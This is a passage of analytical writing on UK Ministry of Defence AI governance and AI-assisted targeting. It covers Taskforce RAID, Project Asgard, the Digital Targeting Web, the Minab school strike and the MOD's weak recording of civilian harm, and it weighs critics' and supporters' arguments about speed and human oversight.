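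In the report, the MOD calls its implementation of responsible AI "formative" and acknowledges gaps in skills and data management. Over half of its organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, but a substantial minority had not, though some of these did not yet use AI. In some places, technical experts were supporting the senior officers on top of their own main jobs. The MOD nevertheless concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This is only partly reassuring, because the conclusion rests on statements the organisations wrote themselves.

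The MOD also uses the report to explain "context-appropriate human involvement" a little further, saying it requires a focus on the human "as the accountable actor", with people stepping in where their legal duties require it, from development through to use. This helps to explain why the MOD and campaigners address different questions. The MOD starts with who will answer for an attack, while campaigners start with who understands and decides on it. The answers can differ because an officer can be fully accountable for a strike he did not foresee.

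Joint Service Publication 936 meets much of the 2023 complaint by making assessments compulsory, giving named people duties, and requiring higher approval for riskier projects. But it does not provide the independent check that Taddeo wanted, because the people who approve projects work for the MOD. The department published only a summary of the yearly statements, and it does not appear to have released the risk toolkit to the general public. Members of Parliament would struggle to find out from the published material whether a high risk score has ever stopped a project.

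### Can principles be measured?

Researchers disagree about what good guidance would look like. Taddeo warned the Lords that practitioners left to themselves might turn broad principles into "simple operational measures" and overlook the need to balance them against each other. Simona Soare, a defence AI specialist at Lancaster University, said in Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield* that she wanted the principles to be measurable.

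Each is right about different principles. A test team can measure reliability by counting how often software mistakes a tractor for a tank in fog. But testing can't determine how many such mistakes are acceptable when the tractor has a driver and the alternative is a tired soldier with binoculars. A scoring system is useful for reporting reliability, but it can easily hide the judgement about acceptable mistakes, because a "medium" looks equally precise for both.

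Even the measurable part is difficult. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviews the publication's requirements and identifies practical obstacles to applying them. According to a summary on the research aggregator Pulse Augur, the findings suggest that methods of assurance, the gathering of evidence that a system is fit to use, need more development. Researchers at Imperial College London found that the maturity of assurance varies widely across defence and security organisations, and that skills shortages in government create demand for outside assessors. These assessors could bring some independence, although an assessor whom the MOD hires and pays is less independent than a regulator.

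### Taskforce RAID and the new advisory group

By June 2026 the department's leaders were mainly worried about adopting AI too slowly. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to all staff, then defence secretary John Healey and four senior colleagues wrote that the UK must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries". They wanted a culture with less "scepticism" and asked staff to "be bold". The last of their eleven points about people and culture was a promise to develop the MOD's legal and ethical framework for AI.

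The letter accompanied the launch of the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The taskforce's work includes processing intelligence and planning operations. According to the UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, it has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" so it can develop technology rapidly. The government said the taskforce would still work within "strict policies and assurance processes" that ensure meaningful oversight.

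The announcement does not specify which controls the taskforce can skip. If they are rules about tendering and spending approvals, skipping them may do little harm and could help small British firms that cannot wait years for a contract. If the exemptions shorten testing, the MOD has made the trade-off that its own panel called questionable two years earlier. The MOD's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page gives the measure of success as "operational advantage delivered", which gives staff a strong reason to hurry.

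Ordinary purchasing has also become faster. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, describes a route that opened in April 2026 and aims to buy software and AI in three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. CSIS supports faster buying but found that none of the reforms so far had created a process that could deliver AI safely and responsibly at the speed operations require.

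In the taskforce announcement, the government also promised an AI Expert Advisory Group, "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel, with technical, "frontier", ethical and operational experts. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) describes the group as a replacement for the panel, with "experts apparently being preferred to ethics". This is a little unfair, because the old panel had plenty of technical members and the new group is supposed to include ethicists. There was also a case for wider expertise, since in 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that had commented on drafts of that year's strategy, asked for a panel on extreme risks from military AI, which specialists in frontier models could help to assess.

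But the announcement included no terms of reference, list of members or commitment to publish minutes, so the openness that the old panel's members had won is not guaranteed. The new group had not met by mid-November 2026, five months after the taskforce was set up.

Some outside proposals for oversight have come from people who accept the case for military AI. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) called for mandatory testing, transparency about how the MOD deploys AI, and a more active British role in shaping international governance. They argued that without such safeguards, rapid investment could undermine the security it is meant to provide. They were particularly concerned about reliance on American technology, which some in Westminster fear the United States could switch off. Andy Burnham's government had agreed AI partnerships with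 Ukraine and the United States in August and September. The partnership with Ukraine gives the UK battlefield data for training its systems.

This argument may be more persuasive in the MOD than a purely ethical one, because commanders have good reason to fear software that fails or stops working in a war. The department has moved some way towards the first proposal. In the June letter, its leaders undertook to work with the government's AI Security Institute to "explore" ways to quickly evaluate any model from any supplier. This is a much weaker commitment than requiring a test before deployment.

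Writing for Action on Armed Violence, Overton criticised the reliance on private contractors. That reliance also affects testing, because a supplier may hold the training data and technical details that an assessor needs. The old panel told the MOD in September 2023 that ethics assurance must extend into industry. A testing rule would have to give assessors a right to suppliers' data and technical details, or the MOD would often be relying on the supplier's own claims.

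## AI targeting: Project Asgard and the Digital Targeting Web

The MOD's rules on AI matter most for software that helps soldiers choose targets. The Digital Targeting Web is the department's programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces through shared data and AI. Project Asgard is the British Army's part of it. Much of what outsiders know about Asgard comes from contract notices, press briefings and campaigners' analysis of them.

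### What outsiders can find out

Drone Wars UK has tracked this work since at least 2018, when it published *Off the Leash*, a study of British research into autonomous drones. The group sends freedom of information requests, reads tenders and compares them with what officers and companies say about trials. Its 2023 article *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* drew on a project list the MOD had released after one such request. In 2026 the group published its own list of 26 MOD programmes. Besides Asgard, it includes Startle for the Royal Navy, Spotter for Defence Intelligence, Castle for cyber warfare and a "virtual assistant" for the RAF's next combat aircraft.

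This method can establish that a programme exists, who supplies it and roughly what it costs. In January 2026 the MOD posted a notice naming 26 companies that had won Asgard contracts, which few people noticed until Drone Wars UK pointed it out to journalists. The method is weaker at showing what the software does. A tender describes what the MOD hopes to buy, and software that can recognise a tank may only label it on a screen. The 2023 headline said the UK was developing technology "that allows autonomous drones to kill", but the text below it said only that the projects "could help" to produce such weapons.

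The method also fails when the MOD refuses to answer. Drone Wars UK reports that the department would not give the group or the national press any details of three RAF programmes called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The names are weak evidence of what the programmes do. Omnia, for instance, is also the name of a contractor that trains soldiers. Nobody outside the department can tell whether the programmes involve tasks such as choosing targets or scheduling repairs.

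### How Asgard handles a target

The Army tried out a prototype of Asgard during a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. From Army statements and press reports, Drone Wars UK pieced together how the system deals with a target:

1. A sensor picks up something that might be a target. The sensor can be a drone, a radar or a soldier's eyes.
2. Lattice, software from the American company Anduril, carries the data over a mesh network, in which devices relay messages for each other.
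3. Altra, software from the German company Helsing, identifies the object and "fingerprints" it.
4. A system called PRIISM takes the target through a legal review, estimates the likely collateral damage and matches the target to a weapon.
5. A person decides whether to strike. The weapons in the trial included Helsing's HX-2 attack drone and the DART 250, a British jet-powered drone that can fly 250 kilometres and destroy itself on the target.

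General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said that this chain used to take hours or even days and now takes "seconds or minutes". The Army does not appear to have published the measurements behind his claim, or figures on how often the software misidentified something. Walker was also describing only the digital part of the chain. A DART 250 flying at 400 kilometres an hour needs more than half an hour to reach a target at its full range. Shortening a legal check by thirty seconds would make little difference to that strike, but it could matter a great deal for artillery a few kilometres from a moving vehicle.

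It is unclear how long the person at the end of the chain had to decide, or how much of the legal review a lawyer carried out. Both facts would help to settle the argument about human control. Asgard has a human in the loop for now, but the i Paper reported after the Army's July 2025 briefing that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if legal and ethical considerations changed. Less than a year later, ministers were re-examining the human role.

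Asgard is meant to be one part of the much larger Digital Targeting Web. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, describes the web as a broad concept that brings together the targeting systems of all the services, rather than a single technology. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example in which a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for an island base and shoots some of them down. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. Few campaigners would object to this use, because the targets are machines that are already attacking and people still make the decision.

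The government announced the Digital Targeting Web in 2025 with a budget of £1 billion. Drone Wars UK found that the Defence Investment Plan includes £1.8 billion for it in the period to 2030, with a further £17 billion expected by 2035 for the web and the MOD's wider digital network together. The MOD has separately said that Asgard has more than £1 billion in funding. It is unclear how much these sums overlap.

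The 26 suppliers have four-year agreements to work on the "Decide" stage of targeting, which comes between sensing a target and striking it. They range from weapons companies such as Anduril, Helsing and Leonardo to BT, Oracle and Deloitte. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes the purpose as developing "autonomous targeting systems", which goes further than the tender. Several of the five lots are for fairly ordinary work such as data integration, storage and training. But the tender covers both "decision-making software" and software that supports decisions, and the MOD has not explained the difference.

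### "Automation by default"

In March 2026 the MOD team behind the Digital Targeting Web held an industry day for suppliers. Its slides listed "strategic principles", two of which critics now use as evidence. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill of RUSI, quotes them as "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

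The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on the slides in November, and summaries of its report give the first principle as "autonomous by default". This differs importantly from RUSI's wording, because automation can mean software that fills in a form, while an autonomous system acts by itself. RUSI's wording is safer to rely on, since its researchers cite the slides directly. Even that wording fits poorly with the 2022 policy, which made teams of humans and machines the default. A slide for suppliers is not official policy, but suppliers will presumably try to build what the customer says it wants.

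Tollast and colleagues thought the second principle "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". They argued that legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps, so they can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. This is a little too strong, because lawyers can do some of their work before a battle, for example by listing every known hospital as a place the software will not propose as a target. An officer with such a list will move faster than one who has to telephone a lawyer about each building, and may well make fewer mistakes.

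But the principle also requires that law and ethics not constrain tempo, which cannot be defended on any reading. A legal check is useful only if it can sometimes stop a strike or delay it for further review. The wording reflects an attitude found beyond one team. Several of the practitioners whom the RUSI researchers interviewed doubted that rigorous safeguards were needed at all, often because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them.

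The criticism carries extra weight because RUSI does not oppose military AI and the paper's sponsors were Fujitsu, Systematic, Thales and Leonardo. Leonardo is also an Asgard supplier. RUSI states that it keeps its independence, and any influence from the sponsors would probably have made the paper less critical of the programme.

The MOD does not appear to have explained the two principles in public. Officials told the RUSI researchers they were trying to increase speed and capacity "while maintaining quality", and one senior policymaker said modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The department did not respond when Computer Weekly asked how it would prevent AI targeting from causing more civilian casualties.

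### Does speed erode judgement?

Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, argues that faster targeting "significantly erodes human oversight" and will inevitably kill more civilians. On this view, people who have to keep up with the machine end up rubber-stamping its proposals. *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, a June 2025 article from Queen Mary University of London, makes a similar case, citing an American think tank's estimate that an AI targeting system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If ten people shared those decisions equally, each would have 36 seconds per decision. Some decisions would be trivial, such as where to send a drone next, but 36 seconds is not long to work out whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or civilians.

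Humanitarian law requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, but it sets no minimum time for doing so. *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023), by Breeze, a lawyer at the University of Birmingham, explained that "feasible" means whatever is practically possible in the circumstances. An army with better sensors and faster software can check more, so the law arguably requires it to check more. Asgard could make attacks more careful if the Army used the hours it saves to check each target again, but the slides suggest that the MOD would rather use them to operate faster.

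But extra time alone would not be enough. Breeze was mainly worried that the human in the loop sees only what an algorithm has already filtered. She gave the example of a 2010 air strike in Takhar, Afghanistan. American analysts were tracking a phone they believed belonged to Mohammed Amin, a Taliban leader they thought had begun calling himself Zabet Amanullah. The strike killed a man whose real name was Zabet Amanullah, a former anti-Soviet fighter travelling with an election convoy. A local official said ten people died. The NATO-led force continued to insist it had hit the right man, but everyone who investigated independently concluded that the analysts had mistaken two people for one.

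The operators in that case had more than seconds to decide. According to Breeze, a simple internet search would have shown that Amanullah led a prominent public life, but once his name was on the target list, the operators treated the checking as done. A longer pause before firing would have saved him only if someone had used it to consult a source outside the system. Critics who focus on speed tend to miss this. The case suggests a more specific demand than slowing down, that whoever approves a strike should have some evidence that did not come from the software proposing it.

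### The Minab school

Drone Wars UK's main example from 2026 is an American strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval medical facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI targeting software, and struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

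Whether AI caused the mistake is disputed. Computer Weekly noted that nobody had confirmed AI selected the school, and other accounts blame human error and outdated intelligence. Palantir says that people, not its software, choose and approve targets. More than six months after the strike, the Pentagon had published no findings. Drone Wars UK relied instead on an investigation by Bloomberg, whose anonymous sources included officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry. The sources said that staff had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days, when similar work in earlier conflicts took weeks or months. They also said that some staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, and some had relied too much on its AI. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

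If Bloomberg's account is right, the cause was probably an error in an old database entry, not software mistaking a school for a barracks. Old entries are often wrong, and the pace left people less time to notice. They also trusted the system to catch an error it was not checking for. This supports the critics' argument about speed and misplaced trust better than their argument that AI is inherently unreliable. It is weaker evidence about Britain, because the US Department of War had also cut the offices responsible for protecting civilians. Tollast and colleagues found it difficult to separate the effects of those cuts from those of the technology.

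Drone Wars UK also argued that when AI allows 1,000 strikes a day, even a 1% failure rate could mean ten incidents of civilian harm daily. The number of wrongful strikes can rise even if AI makes each strike less likely to hit the wrong target. In a hypothetical case, an army without AI makes 100 strikes in a day and 2% of them hit the wrong target, which gives two wrongful strikes. If AI lets it make 1,000 strikes a day and halves the error rate to 1%, it makes ten wrongful strikes. To keep the number at two, it would have to cut the error rate to 0.2%.

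The comparison changes if the enemy has only 1,000 targets worth hitting. The slower army would then need ten days to strike them all and would make 20 wrongful strikes, twice as many as the faster one. The result therefore depends largely on whether AI adds strikes or only makes the same strikes happen sooner. Against an army in open country, it might mostly make them happen sooner. But the MOD's slides set a goal for the number of targets in a given time, and one European general wants to identify 3,000 a day. Goals like these encourage staff to keep finding targets after the obvious ones have gone.

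The argument for AI also depends on the error rate falling. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi analysed American strikes in Somalia for Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. He found that civilian harm increased when the US introduced an early form of Maven, and he found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since a campaign's pace and rules can change at the same time. But it puts the burden of proof on those who promise greater precision.

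### The case for speed

The Army argues for faster targeting because it wants a single British brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a far larger force. Tollast and colleagues estimated that the headquarters of such an army would alone present at least 40 to 45 targets. One of these armies recently also had 170 drone crews, and its jammers, radars and guns keep moving. If British staff take six hours to process a target, it will often have driven away, and its crew may have spent those hours killing British soldiers. The MOD likewise says in the *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* that sharing data widely "allows us to act faster than our adversaries".

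General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped to write the government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review, defended the Digital Targeting Web before the Commons Defence Committee in July 2026. He regretted the word "targeting" and preferred "digital kill web", because he sees the web as the whole system by which commanders will understand and run a battle. It would rank targets and allocate them to weapons, with AI managing the data "supervised by clever people". His claim that no one could manage so much data without AI is hard to dispute, but "supervised" is vaguer. It could mean that people approve each strike, or that they watch a system that approves its own strikes.

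Mike Hart, a retired air vice-marshal, went further in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (2025). He wants AI to turn data into targets "at machine speed" and support hundreds of strikes a day. He also wants commanders near the front to be given authority in advance to make more of the decisions. Hart works for Oracle, one of the Asgard suppliers, so he has a conflict of interest. But the RUSI researchers also concluded that ministers and senior officers could not approve individual strikes in a war on that scale. Junior commanders would have to decide, and some of their decisions would inevitably cause serious civilian harm.

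Speed can also protect civilians. Breeze recalled the Kosovo war, when a NATO aircrew attacking a railway bridge hit a passenger train that appeared as they fired. An automated system might have spotted the train and called off the attack, if it had the authority. A military that took this benefit seriously would design its software to stop strikes as quickly as it proposes them, and campaigners would have little reason to object to that.

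The need for speed is greatest against moving military equipment in a major war, and much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, like the school in Minab. The MOD could let Asgard move quickly against a rocket launcher in a field and still require a slow, independent check before anyone attacks a fixed site in a town. British targeting procedure already separates planned strikes from fleeting opportunities, so such a rule would not be hard to write. Speed also does not guarantee victory. Tollast and colleagues observed that the campaigns in Gaza and Iran were historic in pace and scale, but that neither had yet produced a strategic victory.

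### Counting civilian harm

When the government announced the Digital Targeting Web in 2025, Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence warned that such spending could make violence "more opaque, less accountable, and increasingly automated" (Morning Star, *MoD's £1bn AI spend could make violence 'more opaque, less accountable'*, 2025). His later complaint about the MOD's failure to record civilian harm may be the most practical criticism, and the department's own review largely supports it.

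The MOD commissioned an independent study of how it limits and responds to civilian harm. The study was finished in November 2025, but the department released only a summary. According to Airwars, the study shows that British systems to track, investigate and respond to such harm are missing or inadequate, have fallen into disuse, or would not cope with a modern war. In ten years of bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, the UK acknowledged killing only one civilian.

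Airwars went to a freedom of information tribunal to get the MOD's assessments of that single death, and lost. Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* reports that the judges still agreed with many of its arguments and criticised the lack of any published procedure. The case also shows the limits of information requests when the MOD is determined to resist them.

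Poor records weaken the MOD's case for AI. Supporters of Asgard say it will make strikes more accurate as well as faster. To show this, the MOD would need to know how often British strikes hit the wrong people before Asgard and how often they do so afterwards. It has acknowledged only one death from such errors in a decade, which is not a credible baseline, and it won't have reliable figures for strikes under Asgard unless it starts investigating properly.
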